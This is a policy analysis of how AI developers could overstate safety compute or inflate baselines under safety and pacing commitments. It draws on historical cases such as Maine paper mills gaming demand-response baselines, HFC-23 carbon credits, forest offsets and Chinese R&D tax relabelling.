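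An overseer can reasonably suspect that a developer's cost forecast is too high, but a high forecast doesn't prove that the developer lied. The developer may have based it on the tests it runs today, which engineers will make cheaper within a year. The study also doesn't show how much an overseer should subtract, because its sample contains only rules that somebody had gone back to examine. Of those 25 rules, 8 used market-based incentives, which regulators rarely use, and regulators overestimated the costs of 7 of the 8.

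### Sharp thresholds

A small misstatement can save a developer a lot of money when a penalty starts at an exact number. Suppose the invented developer has raised its safety compute to 9.8 of its 100 units, each unit costs $10 million, and the fine for falling below 10 percent is $50 million. By relabelling 0.2 units of other compute as safety compute, it avoids the whole fine. If the fine were $10 million for each missing unit, the same false report would save it only $2 million.

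The threshold also gives the developer a strong reason to close the gap honestly, since buying the missing 0.2 units costs just $2 million. Once the year ends, though, it can avoid the fine only by changing how it counts. An overseer can give developers more time to close the gap honestly by publishing a running total during the year or letting them make up a small shortfall in the next quarter.

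The incentive is weaker further from the threshold. A developer that still has 5 units of safety compute would have to add 5 more, at a cost of $50 million, to avoid a fine of the same size. It could instead relabel 5 units, but an auditor is much more likely to notice that than the relabeling of 0.2 units. A developer with 12 units has no reason to lie about them and gets no reward for adding a thirteenth. A report of 10.1 percent therefore deserves a closer look than a report of 14 percent.

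Schools have responded similarly to pass marks. Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, describes how schemes that set one fixed standard for everyone, such as the US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, lead schools to concentrate on pupils close to the pass mark. He cites studies of schools that moved resources from untested to tested subjects, exempted disadvantaged pupils from the tests, or cheated outright. An AI developer could do much the same by favouring whatever work the overseer counts as safety, leaving some chips out of the total, or falsifying its logs.

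Rules based on the size of a training run have the same weakness. If safety duties start at a certain number of FLOP, a developer whose run is 1 percent above that threshold can escape all of them by arguing that a preliminary stage was a separate experiment. The argument may even be reasonable, but an overseer who has written a detailed counting rule in advance doesn't have to judge it.

### When this year's result sets next year's target

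Most commitments last for several years, and overseers revise targets as they learn what developers can do. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. The firm must weigh the reward for doing well now against a harder target later. Holding back for this reason is called the ratchet effect.

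Suppose an overseer pays the hypothetical developer $10 million for each unit of safety compute above the target and charges it $10 million for each unit below. The first year's target is 5 units, which the developer already uses. It can add up to 4 more, each of which displaces $6 million of other work. The table shows the developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Target in year 2 | What the developer does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
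|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | Adds 4 units in both years | +16 | +16 | +32 |
| Rises to the year 1 result | Adds 4 units in both years | +16 | −24 | −8 |
| Rises to the year 1 result | Adds 4 units in year 2 only | 0 | +16 | +16 |

With a fixed target, the developer adds 4 units in each of the two years. If the second-year target rises with the first-year result, each unit added in the first year earns the developer $4 million after costs but reduces its second-year reward by $10 million. The developer therefore adds nothing until the second year, and the overseer gets half as much additional safety compute.

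A milder revision would avoid this. If the overseer raised the target by only 30 percent of the first year's excess, each extra unit in the first year would earn the developer $4 million that year and cost it $3 million in the second. The developer would then add 4 units in both years and make $20 million. The overseer would have to ignore most of what it learned from the first year's result, and the developer would have to trust it to stop at 30 percent.

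The ratchet effect can reverse the direction of the false report that a share floor rewards. In a single year, the developer with 5 units wants to report 10. But a developer that has done 14 units of safety work, and expects next year's floor to follow this year's share, also wants to report 10, which it can do by classifying 4 units of mixed work as capability research. An overseer who receives a report of exactly 10 percent can't tell from the number alone whether the developer overstated or understated its safety work.

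Evidence of people holding back comes from tree planting, where firms set workers' piece rates according to how difficult the terrain is. *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) describes an experiment in which a firm committed to the piece rate on one terrain. On a similar terrain, it offered a trial rate and told workers it would raise the rate if, after a few days, they were planting less than workers on the first terrain. Workers who could gain a higher rate by planting slowly were 20 to 40 percent less productive. The reduction was smaller when they had less time left to benefit from a higher rate.

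Macartney also found that a shorter horizon weakens the effect. North Carolina paid bonuses to schools whose pupils met growth targets based on the pupils' earlier scores. High fifth-grade scores raised later targets for schools that taught up to eighth grade, but not for schools that ended at fifth grade. He compared the two types before and after the scheme began, using other grades to allow for separate trends. The scheme raised fifth-grade scores by 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation more in the schools that ended at fifth grade. This suggests that a developer has more reason to hold back at the start of a four-year commitment than near the end.

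Some evidence goes against the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys of senior managers and executives, who resemble the people running AI companies more than tree planters do. Their firms did raise targets after good results, but the managers then found the new targets easier to meet, so the study rejected the ratchet effect for this group. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect in a laboratory experiment, but it nearly vanished once there was competition in the labour market. Competition may not reduce the effect much in AI, because although developers compete fiercely for customers, a developer that thinks its national regulator demands too much can't easily switch to another.

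### Why a promise not to revise is hard to believe

An overseer could remove the problem by promising to leave the targets alone. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) shows what happens when nobody believes that promise. A planner pays a firm for its output over two periods without knowing whether the firm's productivity is high or low. To keep a low-productivity firm in business, the planner has to offer terms that give a high-productivity firm a profit. If first-period output reveals that the firm is highly productive, the planner tightens the terms in the second period until that profit is gone. A highly productive firm therefore has a reason to produce less at first so that it appears less productive.

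The planner can still learn the truth, but it may have to offer a larger bonus for first-period output to make hiding more expensive. The single-period bonus is enough if the firm cares little about the second period and the two kinds of firm differ greatly. If the two kinds are very similar, separating them costs a lot and the planner learns little, so it does better to leave the firm's type hidden. For an AI overseer, this means that when developers differ widely, for example because one has found a much cheaper way of making its models safe, it is worth paying to learn what they could do.

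The planner would do at least as well if it could bind itself to a plan for both periods, since it could bind itself to whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely do so. The planner can change the terms whenever it likes, and its successor may not feel obliged to keep them. Working out terms for every future period is expensive, especially with many firms, and the planner may later get useful information from other sources.

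Most of these reasons apply even more strongly to AI. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a target that looked ambitious in January could be trivial by December, and a government that refused to revise it would be failing at its job. Developers know this, and they also know that an election or a serious accident could bring in an overseer with different views. A promise to revise targets only by a published formula, such as the 30 percent in the example, is easier to believe because it leaves some room to respond to events.

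In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for AI rules that a regulator would have no reason to abandon. Without such a rule, a firm may speed up or stop early to influence what the regulator does next. They recommend a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence about the dangers comes in. Of all the rules that give the best guarantee in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would always want to keep. However, they assume the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled up, so the cap doesn't resolve doubts about the developer's figures.

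### What discourages false reports

A developer also has reasons to report accurately. The most obvious is its reputation, particularly if it sells its products partly on a claim to be careful. But a false report damages that reputation only if others find out, and outsiders cannot check most figures on safety compute. Researchers such as Epoch AI can estimate a developer's total compute from outside, so concern for its reputation gives the developer more reason to report the total accurately than to report accurately the share used for safety.

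Engineers who schedule jobs would notice if the developer relabelled 5 units of capability research, and some of them might object or talk to a reporter, as people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Staff are less likely to expose a false plan, because only a few executives need to know that the developer never intended to use 75 units, and they can tell everyone else that plans changed.

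Securities law adds a penalty for misleading investors once a company sells shares to the public. It applies most clearly to figures that matter to investors, such as total spending and expected growth, and less clearly to how a research job is labeled. Still, it makes inflating a plan riskier. A developer that told a regulator it had planned to use 75 units for capability research, but told investors 60, would have made at least one false written statement.

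Many people at AI companies also care about safety for its own sake. A developer that would give safety 15 percent of its compute without any promise has nothing to gain from lying about whether it meets a 10 percent floor. Caring about safety does less to prevent misclassification, because researchers who believe in their work may honestly count most of it as safety research. The reported share would then be too high even though nobody meant to deceive.

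Every developer under the same promise has the same incentive to misreport, so the incentive isn't evidence that any particular company did. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI gave its safety team far less compute than it had pledged, but they didn't say that it published false figures about it. A company that isn't required to report a figure doesn't need to invent one, because it can decline to answer, as the leading developers did when the Mint columnist asked about their safety staff.

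## How baselines are inflated

Any baseline requires choices about which period to count, which chips to include and how much growth to allow for. A developer knows more about all of these than the overseer does, and can often use them to get the high or low baseline that suits its promise. Companies have used similar freedom in electricity, carbon and forestry schemes, where it can be hard to tell a manipulated baseline from a mistaken one.

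### Five decisions behind one number

The overseer first picks a period over which to measure the baseline. If the developer learns of the choice before the period ends, it can change what it does to inflate the baseline. A past period is safer, but the developer may still argue for the quarter in which it trained its largest model.

The data used can also distort a baseline. Logs may leave out rented chips, or count all the chips reserved for research instead of only those in use. Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 chips for capability research and uses 800 of them. If the baseline counts reserved chips and next year's report counts chips in use, the developer can report that it met a promise to cut by 20 percent without changing anything.

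The overseer then adjusts for growth, because last year's compute does not reliably predict next year's. This adjustment requires a forecast, and usually only the developer has a detailed one.

Someone must also approve the baseline, but a regulator with two analysts may check little more than the arithmetic. Under a treaty, the approving government may even want its own developers to have high baselines, because these make the country's commitment easier to meet.

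Finally, the developer can ask to revise its baseline when circumstances change. It will ask for a higher baseline when chips arrive early, but it has no reason to ask the overseer for a lower one when they arrive late. Revisions will therefore raise baselines on average, even if every request is honest.

### Four rules for setting a baseline

| Rule | Baseline for next year's capability research | What the developer can influence | Weakness even if everyone is honest |
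|---|---|---|---|
| Past average | Its average use over a stated period | Its use in that period, if it knows in time, and what the logs count | Falls far behind when compute grows fast |
| Own forecast | The plan it declares | Almost everything | Plans are often wrong |
| Industry benchmark | Its last use, multiplied by the industry's growth | Its own weight in the industry figure | Ignores real differences between developers |
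| Comparison group | Its last use, multiplied by the growth of similar developers that made no promise | Which developers count as similar | Few are similar, and they may react to the promise |

A past average is the hardest of these baselines to manipulate once the period is over, but it fits AI badly. If compute use for capability research grows fourfold a year, one year's use is a quarter of the next year's plan, and a 20 percent cut from that use is an 80 percent cut from the plan. Averaging the last three years would set the baseline at 11 percent of the plan. Few developers would accept that, so negotiators will add an allowance for growth, which makes the baseline depend on a forecast again.

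An industry benchmark limits how much one developer can inflate its baseline by acting alone. If five developers of equal size each report their growth and one overstates its compute by 25 percent, the industry figure rises by 5 percent. The overseer can remove even that effect by leaving each developer's figures out of its own benchmark. But all five have the same reason to overstate, so it would be better to build the benchmark from figures that none of them supplies.

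A baseline drawn from a comparison group can be too high even if nobody misreports anything. When one developer cuts its research, a rival may buy the chips it gives up. The rival's growth then overstates what would have happened without the promise.

### When compute doubles every six months

In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year. Capability research also grows fourfold if its share of compute stays the same. Suppose the developer promises to keep that research 20 percent below its own forecast. If it declares a doubling time of *d* months, it forecasts growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) and can expand the research by up to 0.8 times that factor.

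| Declared doubling time | Forecast growth in a year | Growth allowed after the cut | Compared with the real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (true) | 4.00-fold | 3.20-fold | 20% less |
| 5.5 months | 4.54-fold | 3.63-fold | 9% less |
| 5 months | 5.28-fold | 4.22-fold | 6% more |
| 4.5 months | 6.35-fold | 5.08-fold | 27% more |

By declaring a doubling time of five months instead of six, the developer can do more research than it had planned and still report a 20 percent cut. The promised cut has no effect once the declared doubling time falls to 5.17 months, only 25 days below the true one. The error compounds over two years, when the true forecast is 16-fold growth and the declared one is 28-fold. Even after the 20 percent cut, the declared forecast allows 39 percent more research than the developer had planned.

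The same manoeuvre would be easy to spot in a slower-growing industry. A company whose output grows 10 percent a year would have to forecast growth of 37.5 percent to meet a 20 percent cut from its forecast without producing less than it otherwise would. An AI developer's forecast of its doubling time can be wrong by a month simply because a data centre opens late, so an overseer who later finds the error will struggle to show that it was deliberate.

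Outside data on growth could narrow the range. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew around fourfold a year, so a forecast of fourfold growth would look ordinary, but a sixfold forecast would need explaining. For the year ahead, an overseer would want chip orders and delivery dates, the dates when new data centres get power, and the developer's spending forecasts to investors. If these supported a doubling time of 5.5 to 6.5 months, compute would grow between 3.6-fold and 4.5-fold over the year. The real cut would be 9 percent if the overseer accepted the top of that range as the baseline, and 28 percent if it insisted on the bottom.

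These data cover total compute, but the promise is about research. A developer whose total compute is known to grow fourfold can still declare 5.28-fold growth in capability research by saying that it had planned to raise research from 50 to 66 percent of its compute. Shipping records can't disprove this claim about its plans, though board papers from before the negotiations might.

### Paper mills that raised their own baselines

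New England's grid operator used to pay large electricity users to draw less from the grid at busy times. It calculated each user's reduction by subtracting their metered draw from a baseline, initially their average draw over the five business days after enrolment. Two paper mills in Maine enrolled in 2007, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) later investigated both.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue normally ran its own generator and took about 16 megawatts from the grid. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how the mill raised its baseline. On each day of the baseline period, it turned the generator down shortly before measurement began at seven in the morning, drew 19 megawatts from the grid, and turned the generator up again when measurement ended at six in the evening. The extra electricity cost about $10,000. The mill then returned to 16 megawatts and collected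 payment for a 3-megawatt reduction on almost every working day until February 2008. The grid operator paid $445,901 in total, of which the mill received $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent on the extra electricity.

The operator kept updating the baseline with new readings, which should have corrected it, but left out every day on which it had accepted a user's offer to cut consumption. Lincoln froze its baseline by offering a cut nearly every day at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour, which was almost always low enough for the operator to accept. A few offers failed, mostly because the mill missed the deadline, and the readings from those days lowered the baseline from 19.4 to 17.7 megawatts by February.

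FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how Rumford Paper did the same on a larger scale. The mill cut its own generation by 30 to 40 megawatts for the five days. This cost $120,000, which it expected to recover within a week. Electricity customers paid $3.34 million for reductions that never took place. Rumford's senior managers had repeatedly asked the consultant who proposed the plan whether it was legitimate, and he told them it was. His firm received 5 percent of the revenue and the broker that enrolled the mill received 10 percent, so neither had a financial incentive to object.

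Lincoln argued that no rule had defined "normal" operation, that its old generator was unreliable, and that nobody had warned it. FERC replied that the rule required only that the mill run as usual. It found that turning the generator down in exactly the measured hours made economic sense only as a way to raise the baseline. The timing made the case unusually clear. FERC would have had a harder time if the mill had turned the generator down around the clock and called it maintenance.

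FERC set penalties of $10 million for Rumford and $5 million for Lincoln, but both companies went bankrupt. Rumford paid $200,000 on top of the money it returned. Lincoln's penalty became a low-ranking claim in its liquidation, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). Both settled without admitting or denying fraud. FERC also assessed $7.5 million against the consulting firm and $1.25 million against the consultant, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013).

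An AI developer could inflate its baseline in much the same way, because it also decides hour by hour what its machines do, and its meters would be accurate throughout. For example, a developer that gives capability research 50 percent of its compute might learn that one coming week will set its baseline. For that week, it takes chips from customers and raises the research share to 62.5 percent. A required 20 percent cut from that baseline then only returns research to its usual 50 percent. The compute taken from customers that week is about a fortieth of what research would have lost in a year of real cuts. This inflation would be harder to detect at a developer than at a mill. A mill's load is steady, so a five-day bump stands out, whereas a developer's research compute jumps whenever a large training run starts.

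### Refrigerant plants and carbon credits

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in developing countries earned credits for cutting greenhouse gases and sold them to polluters in richer countries. Some of the largest projects were at factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22. These factories also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, and destroying one ton of it earned 11,700 credits. By November 2010, 19 such projects had received 52 percent of all the credits issued, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*.

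The scheme's designers had expected manipulation and set two limits based on each factory's history from 2000 to 2004. A factory could claim credits only up to its highest yearly output of refrigerant. It could claim waste gas only up to 3 percent of that output or its own lowest yearly ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, whichever was lower. A higher ratio was worth a lot of money. A factory making 10,000 tons of refrigerant would earn 3.5 million credits a year at a ratio of 3 percent, but only 1.3 million at 1.1 percent.

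*Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a request published by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2010), examined 163 monitoring reports from the projects. Eleven factories kept their ratios of HFC-23 waste to refrigerant at or just above the limit, although these ratios had varied much more before the scheme. One factory made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then slowed or stopped until the first day of the next crediting year. Two factories produced much less waste per ton of refrigerant during periods when they could earn no credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, likewise found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

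The comparison within the same factory is persuasive because the equipment stayed the same and only the payment changed, but it covers only two factories. The UN scheme's expert panel concluded that the allegations were correct in the specific cases but did not describe all the factories. It found that 14 of the 19 had their highest output in the last year of the baseline period, which could mean that they had inflated their baselines. But rising demand for refrigerant and some factories' conversion from making an older product could also explain the high output. Factories that stopped at the yearly limit may have done so because it was a convenient time for maintenance. Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reported that the World Bank also defended the projects, saying that factories outside the scheme were less efficient.

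Even if some baselines were inflated, the scheme as a whole may not have issued too many credits. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 of the projects in China and Mexico. They accept that factories had an opportunity to inflate their baselines, because the programme was announced in 2003 and the baseline period ran through 2004. But the baselines then stayed fixed while demand grew, so factories also destroyed gas for which they received no credit. They find that the over-crediting and under-crediting probably came close to cancelling out. This finding depends heavily on what emissions would have been without the scheme, and their scenarios for developing countries in 2013 range from 3,400 to 17,800 tons of HFC-23.

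In Russia, which took part in a sister scheme called Joint Implementation, the manipulation came after approval. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised waste gas production to unprecedented levels. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied these plants and found that waste gas increased dramatically between 2008 and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national governments regulated 97 percent of the scheme's projects. An AI treaty that let each government approve its own developers' baselines would have the same weakness.

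A more accurate baseline would not remove the incentive to create emissions in order to be paid for cutting them. In a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) models a factory that is worth running only if it earns credits. The authority knows this and would like to refuse the credits, but once the factory is running, refusing would mean that its gas is released into the air. The authority therefore does better to pay, and the owner expects it to. A government that paid developers to cancel dangerous training runs could face the same problem. A developer might prepare a run mainly to sell its cancellation, and once the run was ready to start, the government might still prefer to pay, even if it knew the developer's motive.

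### Forests and matched areas

Forest-conservation projects sell carbon credits for trees that would otherwise have been felled. A project's developer forecasts how much forest the area would lose without protection, and the credits depend on the gap between that forecast and the actual loss. West and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested the forecasts of 12 projects. For each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of unprotected areas that resembled the project area before the project began. The forecasts were consistently higher than the later losses in these controls.

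Part of the gap arose because deforestation fell across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years. An honest forecaster who extended the earlier trend would also have overestimated forest loss.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 26 sites in six countries. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The projects with enough public data had expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, and about 6 percent of those credits corresponded to real reductions.

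Verra, the organisation that sets the rules for most such credits, objected that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued that the forest data were unsuitable, the control areas were poorly matched and some calculations were wrong, and that these problems biased the results against the projects. These objections cast more doubt on the 6 percent figure than on the direction of the error. Poor matching can make a forecast look too high or too low, so it alone wouldn't explain why the Brazilian forecasts all erred in the same direction.

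The overseer of an AI agreement would have far fewer comparison cases than the forest researchers, who could choose among many unprotected areas. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they differ in their customers, chips and plans. If two of them stayed outside the agreement, their growth would be a useful check on the others' forecasts, but too little evidence to set a baseline for any one company.

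### Baselines that are too low

When a developer promises an increase, it benefits from a low baseline. If it expects next year's safety compute to be compared with this year's, it can postpone a large safety project from November to January. This lowers the baseline and adds the project's compute to next year's total.

American education law has dealt with this for decades. The federal government gives school districts money for poor and disabled pupils to add to local spending, but districts would sometimes prefer to use it to replace their own money. "Maintenance of effort" rules therefore set a minimum for what a district itself spends. To receive its full grant for poor pupils, a district must generally have kept its own spending at 90 percent or more of the previous year's. For special education, the minimum is the full amount of the year before, with a few exceptions, such as the departure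 of highly paid staff or a fall in the number of pupils. If a district breaks the rule, the next year's baseline is the amount it was required to spend, not the lower amount it actually spent.

That last provision would be useful in AI because, without it, a developer could let its safety compute fall for one year, pay the penalty, and face a lower target from then on.

Compliance with the second rule, "supplement, not supplant", depends on what the district would have spent without the grant. Nobody can observe this, so in 2015 Congress changed the test for the grants for poor pupils. A district must now show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each school as much as that school would get if it received no federal money. The overseer can check this method much more easily than it can check what the district intended to spend. A developer that received public money for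 safety research could likewise disclose the rule it uses to divide compute among its teams and show that the rule does not depend on the grant.

These protections are imperfect. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon, 2004) found that increases in federal grants for poor pupils raised school spending at first, but within three years districts had cut their own funding enough to offset much of the gain.

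Fast growth would weaken a maintenance rule further. Suppose a developer spent $100 million of its own money on safety last year and would have spent $400 million this year. It receives a $40 million grant and cuts its own spending to $360 million. Safety spending is still $400 million, so the grant has added nothing, yet the developer is $260 million above its $100 million minimum. A rule that required it to maintain safety's share of its total spending would do more to prevent this, provided the initial share was correct.

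### What the remedies cost when plans change

The simplest protection is to use a period that ended before anyone knew it would matter. The mills could not have raised their baselines if the grid operator had used readings from the month before they enrolled. For pacing agreements, a period ending in June 2026 would predate the employees' letter that July. But the figures go out of date. If an agreement started 18 months later, a developer in Gan's scenario would have eight times as much compute, and the overseer would again need a forecast to account for the growth. Old figures are also unfair to a developer that has since bought another company or lost a supplier.

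Benchmarks that the developer can't influence suit cases like the refrigerant plants. The UN suspended the crediting method in 2010, and CDM Watch (2011), now Carbon Market Watch, reported proposals to lower the limit on the waste ratio from 3 percent to 1 or 1.4 percent for every factory. The group had asked for 0.2 percent, well below what any factory had achieved, so that none would gain by producing extra waste. Such a harsh benchmark was feasible because the credits were so profitable. The group calculated that destroying the gas would still make money at $1 a credit once a factory owned the equipment.

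Suppose the benchmark is fourfold growth and every AI developer in a scheme must stay 20 percent below it, at 3.2-fold. A developer that honestly planned sixfold growth would have to cut its plan by 47 percent, while one that planned threefold growth wouldn't have to cut at all. If joining is voluntary, the slow-growing developer will join and the fast-growing one will stay out. Munnings and colleagues call this adverse selection, and it can make a scheme look successful while changing little.

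The forest studies suggest correcting the baseline after the fact by replacing the forecast with what actually happened. If chips arrive late and the developer's total compute only triples, the overseer recalculates the baseline for capability research as threefold growth, and the limit falls from 3.2-fold to 2.4-fold. The developer then gains nothing by overstating expected deliveries. But it won't know its limit until late in the year and might have to stop a training run in December that looked permissible in March. The developer could also raise its limit by buying more chips. Quarterly recalculation would give it more warning, and the overseer could let it offset a small excess in the following quarter.

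The overseer must also decide when to allow revisions. The grid operator found that redesigning its baselines could take more than a year, so in February 2008 it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121. Lincoln's offers immediately stopped succeeding, and baselines could update again, but honest users also lost payments on days when the market price was below the new minimum. For AI, the overseer could adopt a closed list of exceptions, as in special education, and accept only events confirmed by an outside document, such as a supplier's notice of delay. It could also require developers to report events that lower the baseline as well as those that raise it. Such a list will always omit some honest reasons for revision. For example, a developer that drops a planned model because early tests were disappointing would have no supplier's notice to show, so its baseline would still include the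 cancelled training run.

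## How safety spending is overstated

A developer's safety spending total is the sum of thousands of compute jobs, salaries and bills, and the developer decides which of them to include. It can inflate the total by adding false entries, or by choosing the counting rule that gives the highest figure from several that an honest accountant could defend.

### From the chip to the safety total

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 chips for a day to test whether a model lies about its own work. The scheduling software records 24,000 chip-hours and the name of the person who started the job, but somebody has to label the job as safety research. A developer can automate this by labelling jobs by team, but that counts everything the safety team runs, including experiments that help with a product launch, and misses the safety tests that other teams run. Labelling by purpose comes closer to what the overseer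 wants to know, but depends on the researcher's own description. Anthropic plans and assesses its compute in total, not by individual workload, according to the share-sale filing that Gan quotes, and its July estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week. A company that doesn't use such labels to manage its chips has little reason of its own to keep them accurate.

Some computing jobs serve both safety and other purposes. For example, a training run might take 10 units of compute, but only 9.5 without a stage that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer could count the whole run, half of it, or only the extra 0.5 units as safety spending. The extra compute is the best measure of what the developer gave up for safety, and counting the whole run overstates it twentyfold. But to calculate the extra compute, an auditor has to know how the developer would have trained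 the model without the safety stage.

A developer must also divide up costs that no single job causes, such as networks, storage, offices, managers, and idle chips. Suppose these cost $100 million a year, and the safety team has 10 percent of the staff but uses 5 percent of the compute. Dividing the costs by headcount adds $10 million to safety spending, while dividing them by compute adds $5 million. Both methods are normal accounting practice. The developer overstates its effort only if it picks whichever method gives the higher safety figure for each cost, so an overseer should set the methods before seeing any figures.

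The developer may also count work that it had to do anyway. If customers and regulators already require tests that take 4 of its 100 units, it can meet a 5 percent floor by adding 1 unit. Its report would accurately show how much testing takes place, but an overseer who wanted the floor to produce 5 units of new work would get only 1.

Finally, the developer must price its compute to report it in money, and it can overstate safety spending by charging its safety team a higher price than other teams. Suppose each of the 100 units costs $10 million and safety uses 5 of them. Safety then accounts for $50 million of $1 billion, or 5 percent. If the developer charges its safety team three times the cost and everyone else the actual cost, safety spending rises to $150 million and total spending to $1.1 billion. Safety's reported share becomes 13.6 percent, although it still uses 5 units. If safety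 uses a share *s* of the compute and the developer multiplies the price of safety compute by *k*, the reported share is *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*). Multiplying the price by about 2.1 raises the reported share from 5 to 10 percent.

The developer might justify the higher price by saying that the safety team's jobs ran on chips rented at short notice, which cost more than chips rented on long contracts. But in a shared pool, where any job can run on any chip, assigning the more expensive chips to the safety team is a bookkeeping choice.

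Comparing the internal charges with the real bill would expose the extra $100 million. But the developer could avoid that by charging safety teams $27.3 million a unit and all other teams $9.1 million. The charges would then add up to the true $1 billion, and safety's share would still be 13.6 percent. A rule that every team pays the same price for the same chip prevents both schemes. Stating the promise in chip-hours of a standard chip avoids the problem altogether, though it leaves out salaries. If the developer instead marked up all its compute threefold, safety's share would stay at 5 percent, but a government that reimbursed safety spending would receive a bill for $150 million instead of $50 million.

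### Five hard cases

Even perfect records don't determine what counts as safety work. The table lists five activities that people commonly call safety work, with invented compute figures for a developer that has 100 units.

| Work | Units | Reason to count it | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | 4 | The same training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests | Customers won't pay for a model that ignores them |
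| Monitoring AI agents | 3 | It can stop harm as it happens | It grows with the activity it monitors |
| Security | 1 | Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model | The developer would guard its trade secrets anyway |
| Evaluations needed for release | 1 | They can reveal a danger before launch | The developer can't launch without them |
| Interpretability | 1 | It may reveal what a model is aiming at | It also helps engineers improve models |

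The developer reports 10 percent if it counts everything that reduces harm, but it may report only 1 percent, for interpretability, if it counts just the work it would drop without an interest in preventing harm. Even without that interest, it would keep most of the instruction training, which makes the product usable, and most of the security. Monitoring is harder to classify, because a developer has commercial reasons to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files but fewer to look for signs that a model is deceiving the developer's staff.

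Even a legally required evaluation is a real safeguard if its result could change what the developer does, for example by delaying a launch. If the developer has already announced the date and would release the model whatever the result, the test provides no protection, even though it uses the same number of chip-hours.

The case for a broad definition is that some safety work happens outside safety departments, as Anthropic said when it objected to Glass.ai's count of its safety staff. A narrow definition could also do harm by rewarding a developer for moving safety work out of its main training runs, where it affects the product, and into a separate team whose chip-hours are easy to count. IFP's pacing proposal goes further and supports research that makes society more resilient to AI. If that research counted, a developer's safety total could include tools that help hospitals defend their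 networks, and those tools may well prevent more harm than another interpretability paper.

The argument for a narrow definition is that a spending promise should lead to work the developer wouldn't otherwise do. If all five kinds of work count, the developer in the table already meets a 10 percent floor. Spending in broad categories also grows without a promise, as monitoring does when a developer runs more agents.

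These arguments concern different questions, so an overseer can use different definitions for different purposes. For disclosure, the developer can report each kind of work on a separate line, and readers can add up the lines they care about. A promise should name the lines it covers, preferably a narrow list. The developer will then have a reason to move work onto those lines, but an auditor can see which other lines shrank.

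### Relabelled research in China

Governments that reward companies for research also struggle to tell real work from relabelled work, and one Chinese tax rule made it possible to measure the difference. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a programme that taxed the profits of qualifying high-technology firms at 15 percent, compared with a normal rate of 25 percent from 2008. To qualify, a firm had to report research spending above a set share of its sales, which from 2008 was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large firms.

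In tax records for 2011, firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size but not at the thresholds for other sizes. To estimate what these firms would have reported without the tax cut, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to firms too far from the threshold to respond to it, then extended the curve across the range near the threshold. Reported research in that range was above the curve by 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium-sized ones and 10 percent for small ones.

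The increase was partly real and partly relabelling. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. A firm that relabels travel costs as research reports lower non-research administrative expenses. These expenses dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

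Chen and colleagues then fitted a model in which each firm chooses how much real research to do and how much to relabel. On average, relabelling made up 24.2 percent of the research that firms reported. This is a share of all reported research, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was false. The share ranged from 4.3 percent for the firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent for the firm at the ninetieth. Firms that found it hardest to expand real research generally relabelled the most. Real research rose too, by 16.4 percent at the median firm that joined because of the tax cut.

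Other expenses might have dropped for innocent reasons. Some firms may have cut their office costs to pay for research, or counted research they had overlooked. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, most of their estimates hardly changed. If most of the drop was genuine, however, the share of relabelled research would be much smaller.

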